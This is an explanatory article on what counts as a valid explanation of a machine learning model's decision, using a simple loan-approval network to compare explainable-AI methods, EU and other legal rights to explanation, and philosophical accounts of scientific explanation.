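# What counts as a valid explanation of a machine learning model's behaviour, and whether explanations can be theories

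## Models, explanations and theories

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that an algorithm has adjusted to fit examples. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applications. People who get an unwelcome decision often want to know why, and in the European Union and elsewhere the law entitles some of them to an explanation. The engineers who built the model often cannot explain its outputs by inspecting it. Researchers call a model a black box when people can observe its outputs but cannot follow how it produces them from its inputs, because the process is secret or too complex.

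Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of machine learning models. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this work, which predates the name, back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a built-in explanation component. The field now has many methods but no agreed standard for a good explanation. The two most important questions here are whether these methods give people what the law requires, and whether any of them can yield a theory of a model, a lasting, testable account of its behaviour from which people can derive answers to many questions, including ones nobody had in mind when writing it.

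### How a model turns an application into an answer

A lender's model takes as input a short list of values, called features, that describe an applicant. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an applicant whose record begins with the name John, the age 18 and the occupation plumber. A classifier (a model whose output is a category) takes this record and outputs "No".

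From here on, the example is a simpler lender. Its model uses two features and approves an applicant only if monthly income is at least €3,000 and debts are at most €10,000. Someone with an income of €2,000 and debts of €20,000 applies, and the lender refuses. The rule is deliberately simple so that a reader can check any proposed explanation against it. The people in the example cannot do this, because the applicant sees only the refusal and the lender's engineer has a file of numbers that a training algorithm fitted to past loans.

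Numbers can hold a rule like this in the following way. The building block of a neural network is the artificial neuron, which computes f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), as *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) sets out. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the products and a further number b, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function σ. Let σ be a switch that gives 1 when the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Three neurons are then enough for the lender:

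- A = σ(1 × income + 0 × debts − 3,000)
- B = σ(0 × income − 1 × debts + 10,000)
- output = σ(1 × A + 1 × B − 2)

For the refused applicant, the total in A is 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000, so A is 0. The total in B is −20,000 + 10,000 = −10,000, so B is also 0. The output neuron then has a total of −2 and outputs 0, which means a refusal. An applicant with exactly €3,000 and €10,000 would get 1.

A person chose each of this network's nine weights and biases to do one job, so anyone who knows what the inputs stand for can read the rule off them. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that when a model is trained, developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the final values of the weights. Those values can interact nonlinearly, so someone who knows them all may still be unable to follow how an input becomes an output. A trained network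 that gave the same answers about loans might spread the income test over dozens of neurons, each of which also did part of the debt test.

Real lenders mostly use models other than neural networks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on European Central Bank (ECB) workshops with 13 banks, which mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring. A single decision tree is a flowchart of tests and would suit the two-threshold rule well, but Martens and colleagues count random forests and XGBoost, which combine many trees, as black boxes. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), six banks described their credit-scoring systems as fully explainable and three as partially so, but the banks had no common understanding of what "explainable" means.

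### What the numbers leave out

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that having every weight of a network does not amount to having an explanation of it. A researcher with a trained network can compute any internal quantity, and in that sense has a complete description. But neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They attributed this to the networks' lack of compactness. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways, but nobody knows a comparably short list for Go. Researchers could not easily compress networks trained to classify photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not interpret the compressed versions either.

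Part of that picture is now out of date. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could identify the video game they had trained a small network for when given only the network's 17,253 weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each identified the game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

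Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three further games. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed what the player's actions did. In Whac-A-Mole, it mistook the action that whacks a mole for one the player avoids. Results were better for a network that Astra itself had written, weight by weight, to play Breakout. Two language models translated it into ordinary program code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. That network has 20,486 weights, so length alone does not make weights unreadable. Astra had set only 4% of them, with a median size of 10, to carry out an explicit plan, whereas a network trained on Breakout used nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08.

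Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) found similar results in a larger experiment, reported in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could write analysis programs but could run a network at most 50 times. It solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the supplied weights alone. Of its 243 failures, 228 concerned trained networks where the right answer also depended on behaviour on real data that Astra did not have. A newer version, Astra 6.2, did far better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so the present failure rate is not a fixed limit.

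Greater skill at reading weights would not close every gap, however, because the weights do not contain everything people want to know. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of a network that sorted photographs into ten categories, but not the category names. Claude correctly found that the outputs fell into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude found the groups again but got every pair of categories it interpreted wrong, because it had assumed the order normally used in this well-known dataset. Most of Ahmed's tests were single runs, so they are weak evidence about Claude's abilities, but more runs would not supply the missing names, because the weights do not record that output 2, for example, means "bird".

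The same holds for the nine numbers in the loan network. They contain 3,000, but a reader cannot tell from them that the figure is a monthly income in euros or that an output of 0 means a refusal. They also do not contain a reason for drawing the line at €3,000 rather than €2,500. Any such reason lies in the past loans and the lender's policy.

### Four people ask why

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the disagreement over what "explainable" means to the different communities that use the word. Zednik makes a similar point using the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which is always relative to a person and a time. A system is opaque to someone who does not, at that time, know the elements that matter for explaining it. Those elements differ from person to person, and so do the questions people ask about the refused loan.

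The applicant asks why the lender said no instead of yes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, found that everyday why-questions are contrastive in this way, and that people expect an explanation to select one or two causes, rarely the complete set. A good answer here is short: the income was €1,000 too low and the debts were €10,000 too high.

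The lender's engineer wants to know which steps of the computation produced the 0, and whether one of them is a fault. An answer for her mentions neurons A and B. A regulator asks whether the lender may use these thresholds at all and whether the model applies them alike to everyone, which no single refusal can settle. For a scientist the refusal is one observation among many. She asks what regularity lies behind all the model's outputs, and might want to know whether a very high income could ever make up for debts of €20,000. (It could not, since approval requires both conditions.)

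*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) sorts the questions one might ask when a model rejects an applicant into five clusters. It finds that most XAI work had concentrated on the features of the individual case, and that questions such as what would have happened with different training data had received much less attention.

Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict repayment accurately from features that do not cause it. Raising the applicant's income to €3,000 and cutting their debts to €10,000 would certainly change the output, but the model's rule does not show whether these changes would make the applicant more likely to repay.

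### The vocabulary of explanation methods

Most XAI methods are post-hoc: a separate algorithm produces the explanation after the model has been trained. Martens and colleagues see some irony in responding to one complex system by adding another. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as one loan refusal, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance that nobody with debts above €10,000 gets a loan.

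Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in an output. For the refused applicant, a method might assign half to income and half to debts, but any split involves a choice, since either the low income or the high debts would have been enough for a refusal. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had an income of €3,000 and debts of €10,000. A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box, either around one case or for all inputs. A flowchart with two tests could serve as a surrogate for the lender's network.

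Two standards, faithfulness and comprehensibility, recur in judging all of these. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does or how it does it. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender blames a refusal on "employment stability" when its model does not use that feature, so the explanation is unfaithful. Comprehensibility is how well the intended audience can understand the explanation. An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other. The nine numbers are perfectly faithful but of no use to most applicants. Everyone understands "your finances were too weak", but that explanation leaves out both thresholds.

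Even a faithful and comprehensible explanation can mislead by what it omits. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that truthfully tells a woman she would have been approved if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller loan. The lender withholds another true counterfactual, that the model would have approved her if she had been a man.

### Description, explanation, justification and theory

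People use the word "explanation" for four different things that are better kept separate. A *description of the computation* lists the model's weights and operations. An *explanation of one output* identifies which of those weights and operations made the difference to that output.

A *justification* gives reasons why a decision was right or lawful. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts the view that explanations differ in kind from justifications, since an explanation describes how a decision came about and a justification gives reasons for accepting it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) instead treats explanation as a part of justification, which also gives reasons why the decision was right and just. Suppose a lender's model refuses someone a loan because of their postcode, and the lender defends the refusal by pointing to their low income. Low income may be a good reason to refuse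 a loan, but it is a false account of how this refusal came about. Calling both the cause and the defence "the explanation" hides the problem. Conversely, "your debts exceeded €10,000" can accurately explain a refusal and still leave open whether €10,000 is a defensible limit.

A *theory of the model* covers more cases than an explanation of one output. For example, the counterfactual given to the first applicant does not cover another applicant with an income of €5,000 and debts of €12,000. The lender's rule, treated as a theory, predicts that this second applicant will be refused, and an approval would refute it. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose building such theories as records that people maintain for as long as the model is in use. They describe the record as a source from which people derive explanations as questions come up, and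 insist that it is not itself an explanation.

With the list of weights, anyone can run the network on any applicant, but each run gives the answer for only one applicant. No finite number of runs can settle for certain whether a high enough income could outweigh debts of €12,000, because that question covers all possible applicants. It can be answered immediately from the rule. In the nine-number network, the gap between description and theory is small because the rule is visible in the numbers. The gap widens as networks grow and when the weights are learned in training rather than chosen by a person.

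The lender's rule is enough to derive the applicant's counterfactual and to answer the regulator's question about whether the model treats like cases alike. The engineer would need more, because a rule about incomes and debts doesn't specify which neurons implement it. However accurate a theory of the model is, the regulator can't determine from it whether €3,000 is a fair threshold.

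## What the law asks an explanation to do

The best-known legal right to an explanation of an automated decision comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The phrase "right to explanation" does not appear in its binding articles, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that it does. Two newer EU laws, on AI and on consumer credit, explicitly provide for explanations. All three laws are fairly exact about who can ask for an explanation and when, but much vaguer about what it must contain.

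### The provisions of the GDPR

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

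Articles 13, 14 and 15 require an organisation that takes such decisions to give the people concerned "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing is likely to mean for them. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. Under Article 12, the information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

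An explanation of the decision itself comes up only in Recital 71. EU legislators use recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, to set out the law's purpose. In Recital 71, they repeated the safeguards of Article 22 and added a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

If the lender's model refuses the loan applicant with no human involved, the applicant can ask for a human review and for information about the model's logic. Lawyers disputed whether that information had to explain the particular refusal.

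### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) predicted that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could tell which features mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to members of a minority. Companies that violate the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

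The best-known rebuttal is Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that an organisation can explain how its system works in general or why it reached a specific decision, and can do so before or after deciding. Only the general kind is possible before a decision. A lender can say that its model uses income and debts, but it cannot give the reasons for refusing someone who has not yet applied. They argued that the GDPR required only the general kind, and called this a "right to be informed".

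Their case rested partly on the text of Article 22, which sets out the minimum safeguards and does not include an explanation. The right to one appears only in a recital, which can help a court interpret an unclear article but cannot create a rule, as the EU's court had held in 1989. The drafting history also supported their case. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation in the article itself, but the member states' governments preferred to put it in a recital, and the final law followed the governments. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 do not provide the right either, because organisations must give the information those articles require before there is any decision to explain. Wachter and colleagues did accept that courts might one day interpret Article 22's requirement of "suitable measures" to include a right to explanation.

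Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied later in 2017 that the debate had neglected the most relevant words, which give people a right to "meaningful information" about the logic of a decision. They argued that this is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. The information has to be meaningful to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training, and the test is what she can do with it. For example, she should understand a refusal well enough to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

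They did not want the law to prescribe a method. Even a rule that every explanation must list the principal factors might exclude useful models that people could explain in another way. But they accepted that if a technology cannot provide what the law demands, nobody may use it unless the technology or the law changes.

The drafting history is good evidence that legislators chose not to write an explicit right into Article 22. It is weaker evidence about Article 15, which has its own wording and can be invoked after a decision. The distinction between system and decision also matters less when the model is simple. Wachter and colleagues granted that people can in principle predict the reasons for a decision when an organisation fully discloses such a model. Anyone who knows the lender's two thresholds can work out why they were refused. If the model is a black box, a general description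 of the system does not explain an individual refusal.

### When a credit score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law when national courts refer questions to it, and the national courts then decide the cases. Its first important ruling on these provisions was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting, for instance, whether someone will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

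If that last argument had succeeded, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her information about the logic of a decision, because it would not have made one, and the lender could not have explained a score that someone else had calculated. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. According to the German court's findings, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score itself significantly affects the applicant. Calculating it therefore counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result.

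The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Wachter and colleagues had found the text ambiguous, because one could also read it as only a right to object.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had already told CK, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more.

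In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that CK could not understand from this how her score was produced. The agency provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, considered the agency's duty fulfilled. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

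The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether people must be able to verify what an organisation tells them about a decision. This mattered in CK's case because the information she had received showed that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The CJEU reasoned that the information is meant to let people comment on a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result. This goes beyond the "right to be informed" of 2017. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the calculation is.

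The CJEU considered neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step concise and intelligible enough, so sending the person either one is not sufficient. The nine numbers of the lender's network would therefore fail, however faithful they are. The two thresholds would probably pass, although they are also a formula, because an applicant can understand them quickly.

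The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. An organisation would also breach the duty if it gave a clear account of a method it did not use. In CK's case, the Court required the agency to explain how it had reached the actual profiling result if the Vienna court established that this result differed from what the agency had told her.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept, for example, an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the Court did not specify which changes an organisation has to report, so a lender could still pick true but misleading ones, as in Martens and colleagues' example of the woman whose sex counted against her.

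Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which fits the Court's reasoning but is not binding.

The CJEU gave applicants less means of verifying an explanation than the Vienna court's expert had wanted. People can check their own data through the general right of access. Other people's scores are those people's personal data, and a formula may be a trade secret. If an organisation objects to disclosure on either ground, it must hand the material to the competent court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An applicant may therefore have to rely on a judge or an official to establish that an explanation is true.

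Secrecy can limit an explanation under this procedure, but a state may not decide in advance that secrecy always takes priority. An Austrian provision did roughly that by generally excluding access that would endanger a trade secret. The website datenschutz-notizen later reported that the provision had not been repealed but that Austrian courts and authorities could no longer apply it.

### Rights under other laws

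The GDPR's condition that a decision be solely automated excludes many cases in which a person makes the final choice but relies on a model. Other laws set different conditions.

| Law | Trigger | Who must answer | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | The organisation responsible for the processing | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest |
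| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system, with legal or similarly serious effects, that the person believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation using the system | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision; a chance to state a view |
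| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation responsible for the processing | Information about the decision; human intervention; a chance to respond and contest |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | The organisation responsible for the processing | A review and, on request, information about criteria and procedures |
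| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major effect on the person's rights and interests | The organisation processing the data | An explanation; the right to refuse a solely automated decision |

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. It classes certain uses of AI, including recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk. Under Article 86, a job applicant rejected on the basis of a model's ranking could ask for an explanation, even if a manager signed the rejection. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which are the systems Article 86 covers.

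Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, and concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. For consumer loans, he regards the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive as the central provision. Its rules have applied since November 2026 and are much easier to trigger, because the assessment need only *involve* automated processing. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each refusal.

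The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new articles, which have been in force since February 2026. They allow solely automated decisions more widely than EU law does, subject to the safeguards in the table, but keep stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The UK GDPR also keeps the right of access to meaningful information about the logic involved in these decisions, but the CJEU's rulings of 2023 and 2025 do not bind UK courts.

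Brazilian organisations may withhold trade secrets from a person who asks for an explanation, but the national data protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination. The United States has no general equivalent of these rights, although lenders must give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit.

### Understanding, checking and contesting

Most of these laws give people both information and a way to act on it, such as a human review. People should be able to understand a decision, check whether it was correct and lawful, and contest it if it was not. An explanation may serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

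A lender might tell an applicant, "Your income was below €3,000 and your debts were above €10,000." The applicant can understand this explanation and can notice if the lender had the wrong income on file. But it contains no evidence that the model followed this rule. For that, the applicant would need something like the list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert proposed. The explanation also doesn't help anyone who wants to contest the thresholds themselves or show that the model treats women and men differently.

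Explanations also have uses in law outside data protection. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared what several fields of European and German law require of explanations. Company directors who follow a model's recommendation remain legally responsible for the decision, so they need to be able to check whether the recommendation is plausible. A loan applicant wants to question an unfavourable result. For product safety, the behaviour of the whole model matters more than any single output.

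Fresz and colleagues concluded that each field requires different properties of an explanation and that existing methods do not fully provide them. The methods fell furthest short on faithfulness and on reliable estimates of how far one can trust an explanation. They also considered requirements that no algorithm can meet alone. An organisation may have to store an explanation so that others can examine it later, or give people a way to object to an explanation they believe is false.

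### A technical account or a legal justification

Whether an organisation must also defend the decision is still in dispute. On the narrow reading, a technical account is enough, such as a list of the data and the weight of each factor. Some courts have required only that, and only for the system as a whole. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required a company to disclose the weights that applied across all cases, but not the reasons for the individual result. That position is hard to maintain under the GDPR after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which covers the result as well as the mechanism.

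Górski defends a broad reading, under which the lender also owes the applicant a legal justification. The justification would set out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them with an argument that the applicant or a supervisor can follow. He argues that developers created explanation methods for their own purposes, such as finding faults, and that consumers cannot act on the raw output. A company that passes this output on complies formally, but the customer gains nothing, which he calls "regulatory fiction".

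Górski's main analogy is with judges. People expect a judgment to give reasons that they can assess and, if necessary, challenge on appeal, not to report which neurons fired in the judge's brain or what mood the judge was in. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than note that an expert has testified, and Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a score.

Official practice offers some support for the view that an explanation should justify the decision. Under guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation should tell people why it considers the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. According to Górski, the Berlin data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

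The wording of the 2025 ruling supports a position in between. The "procedure and principles actually applied" explain how a result came about, and the CJEU did not require the agency to show that the result was right. It cited a passage of the same guidelines under which an organisation should find simple ways to convey the rationale *or* the criteria, so criteria alone may be enough. The Court's argument from purpose supports Górski more, because an applicant can hardly contest a threshold without knowing the reason for it. His reading therefore describes what applicants need more convincingly than it describes what the GDPR already requires.

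The analogy with judges also has a limit. An appeal court can often evaluate a judge's stated reasons without asking what the actual reasons were, but a discrimination case depends on those actual reasons. A respectable argument about low income could hide a refusal based on a postcode. Górski reduces this danger by asking for a justification in addition to an explanation. But he also proposes that language models could draft the justifications, and concedes that the results might be only "seemingly convincing".

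A more basic objection is that legal reasoning and machine learning reach decisions in different ways. Goodman and Flaxman quote Jenna Burrell, who contrasted a model's mathematical optimisation with "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A lawyer applies a rule to the facts of a case, whereas SCHUFA, as the CJEU describes its method, assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others did. An applicant who keeps asking why will eventually hear that similar people failed to repay, which is a statistical finding about others, not a rule the applicant broke.

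Lawmakers do have ways of judging statistical reasoning, however. Under the German provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, a company may use a score only if a recognised scientific method can show that the underlying data are relevant to the prediction, and only if the score was not calculated from addresses alone. (The German court doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR.) The Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. A lender could use evidence about its model as a whole to show that the model meets such standards, but it would still need a faithful explanation to show how the model led to a particular applicant's refusal.

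### "Explainability" in policy documents

In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy documents, laws and technical standards that the EU, the US and the UK had produced since 2018. They found that these documents often relied on coarse notions of what an explanation is.

The European Commission's 2018 AI strategy presented explainability as a general aim connected with trust, and its 2020 White Paper barely mentioned it. Between the two, the Commission's expert group on AI instead used the word "explicability", which covered what a system can do, what it is for, and how and why it produces its outputs. A company could state the purpose of its software in one sentence, but explaining how and why the software produces its outputs can take a research project.

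The AI Act is not much more precise. High-risk systems must allow the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output", and the legislators warned in a recital on law enforcement about systems that are not "sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented". Fresz and colleagues object that it remains unclear what would be sufficient, and hoped technical standards would supply the details. But Nannini and colleagues found that the people who write such standards have no agreed definition of explainability either.

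They attribute the vagueness partly to the lack of consensus on what makes an explanation of an algorithm valid, and warn that this vagueness gives whoever provides the explanation a great deal of discretion.

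## What philosophers of science require of an explanation

Policymakers have no agreed standard for a valid explanation of an algorithm, but philosophers have debated what makes explanations valid for much longer. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo trace this history in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), starting with Aristotle, who separated knowing that something is so from knowing why. Later, the physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem wanted to judge theories by how well they describe the facts, not by what they explain. The modern debate began in 1948 with a paper by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim.

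### Hempel: deducing the event from a law

Hempel held that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law that the deduction needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives his example of a law, "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure", which helps explain why a particular heated gas expanded. His other example, "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", may be true, but it is not a law and does not explain why any member is bald. The deduction is meant to show that the event was to be expected. Where the law is only statistical, Hempel accepted premises that make the event highly probable, as when a doctor cites penicillin to explain a patient's recovery from an infection.

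The refused loan fits this pattern if the lender's rule stands in for a law:

- The model approves an applicant if and only if monthly income is at least €3,000 and debts are at most €10,000.
- This applicant has an income of €2,000 and debts of €20,000.
- Therefore, the model refuses this applicant.

A well-known counterexample shows that a sound deduction is not enough for an explanation. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, if the lender's model refuses someone with debts of €8,000, one can deduce from its rule that their income is below €3,000, but the refusal does not explain why their income is low.

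The other counterexample comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so it follows that he will not get pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, the lender's model refuses everyone called John who earns less than €3,000. We can deduce a particular John's refusal from this, although his name made no difference. Anyone who searches a model's outputs for regularities can find many like this one.

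### Salmon: tracing causes

Salmon first tried to exclude irrelevant factors with statistics, counting a factor as relevant only if it changes the probability of the outcome. Among applicants who earn less than €3,000, the model refuses applicants named John as often as everyone else, so the name is irrelevant. But probabilities alone do not determine what causes what. Barometer readings correlate with storms because air pressure affects both, and other causal arrangements could produce the same statistics. If poorer applicants tend to live in certain postcodes, refusals will be more common there even if the model never receives a postcode.

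By 1984 Salmon had come to think that we explain an event by tracing the physical causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff, whereas a moving shadow cannot. To explain the refused loan, we would follow the applicant's figures through the computer, including neurons A and B, to the output. This account solves the flagpole problem because the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

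Irrelevant factors remain a problem, however. A cue stick gives a billiard ball both momentum and a smudge of blue chalk, and the ball passes both on to the next one. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that Salmon's account offers no way to identify the momentum as the relevant factor. The same problem arises in the lender's network, where neuron A receives the applicant's debts but multiplies them by zero. Someone tracing the signals would find debts among A's inputs, although no amount of debt could change A's output.

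A complete causal record can also fail to show which details matter to the outcome. Nobody could follow the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a container of gas, and even someone with a record of all their paths could overlook that countless other paths would have led to the same pressure. Similarly, many other sets of a model's weights would have led to the same refusal.

### Woodward: what would have happened otherwise

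Woodward (2000) proposed that explanatory relationships are those that people could in principle use for manipulation and control, because they show how one thing would change if others did. On this account, an explanation combines a generalisation with the actual values of the factors it mentions. The generalisation must be at least roughly true, give the actual outcome for the actual values, and correctly give a different outcome for at least one other set of values. The change from one set to the other must be an intervention, meaning that it affects the outcome only through those factors.

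This handles both counterexamples. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not make the pole grow. If John Jones stopped taking the pills, he still would not get pregnant. Applied to the refused loan, the test gives these results:

| Intervention | Income | Debts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 | €20,000 | Refusal |
| Change the name | €2,000 | €20,000 | Refusal |
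| Raise the income only | €3,000 | €20,000 | Refusal |
| Cut the debts only | €2,000 | €10,000 | Refusal |
| Raise the income and cut the debts | €3,000 | €10,000 | Approval |

The explanation has to treat income and debts as a pair, because someone who changed only one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that they matter as little as the name.

Woodward's minimum standard for an explanation is low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, many single true claims count as explanations on his approach, as long as they answer a question about what would have been different. The applicant's counterfactual therefore qualifies, but the full rule can be used to answer many more such questions, including those of other applicants.

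Woodward also thinks that generalisations can explain without being laws of nature. Biologists explain inheritance with Mendel's law of segregation, although it has exceptions, and economists explain behaviour with principles that hold only in some circumstances. The lender's rule is even more limited, since it holds for one company's software until the next update, but it meets Woodward's conditions.

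### Kitcher: many results from few patterns

As Páez notes in *Axe the X in XAI*, Philip Kitcher saw explanation as giving a unified account of a range of phenomena. The fewer patterns of argument people need to derive those phenomena, the better the explanation. All the lender's decisions follow from one pattern, which compares an applicant's income and debts with two thresholds. A rule about people called John would unify less, because every other name would need another rule. Inferring incomes from refusals also unifies less, because it works only for some applicants. If someone's debts are above €10,000, their income can't be inferred from a refusal.

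Of these accounts, Kitcher's comes closest to describing what a theory of a model would have to achieve, because it is about bodies of knowledge rather than single events. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that they could not say what it takes to explain a general law, and Salmon (1990) wrote that, as far as he knew, Hempel never returned to the problem. The problem matters for machine learning because someone who asks why a model treats all its applicants as it does wants an explanation of a generalisation.

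### Miller and Räz: which question, and for whom

Miller brought into XAI the finding that people ask contrastive questions and expect selective answers. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), Räz illustrates contrast with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", the answer may be that the alternative was pie and Adam was watching his diet.

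Räz does not accept that all explanations are contrastive. An applicant can ask an open question, such as "Why did I get this result?", and if the model is simple enough, the lender can answer by stating the whole rule. He also argues that contrasts between models or training data deserve more attention. An applicant might ask why this lender's model refused her when last year's version would have approved her. He warns against assuming that a model's inner workings are irrelevant to applicants. Even if they ask only about the output, a good answer may have to draw on how the model computes it or how the developers trained the model.

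Räz regards some dependence on the audience as necessary for explanation but treats radical dependence as a threat to objectivity. The audience can determine which question needs an answer, but the answer must be true regardless of who hears it. If satisfying the listener were enough, a lender could explain a refusal with a comforting falsehood.

### Are neural networks already explainable?

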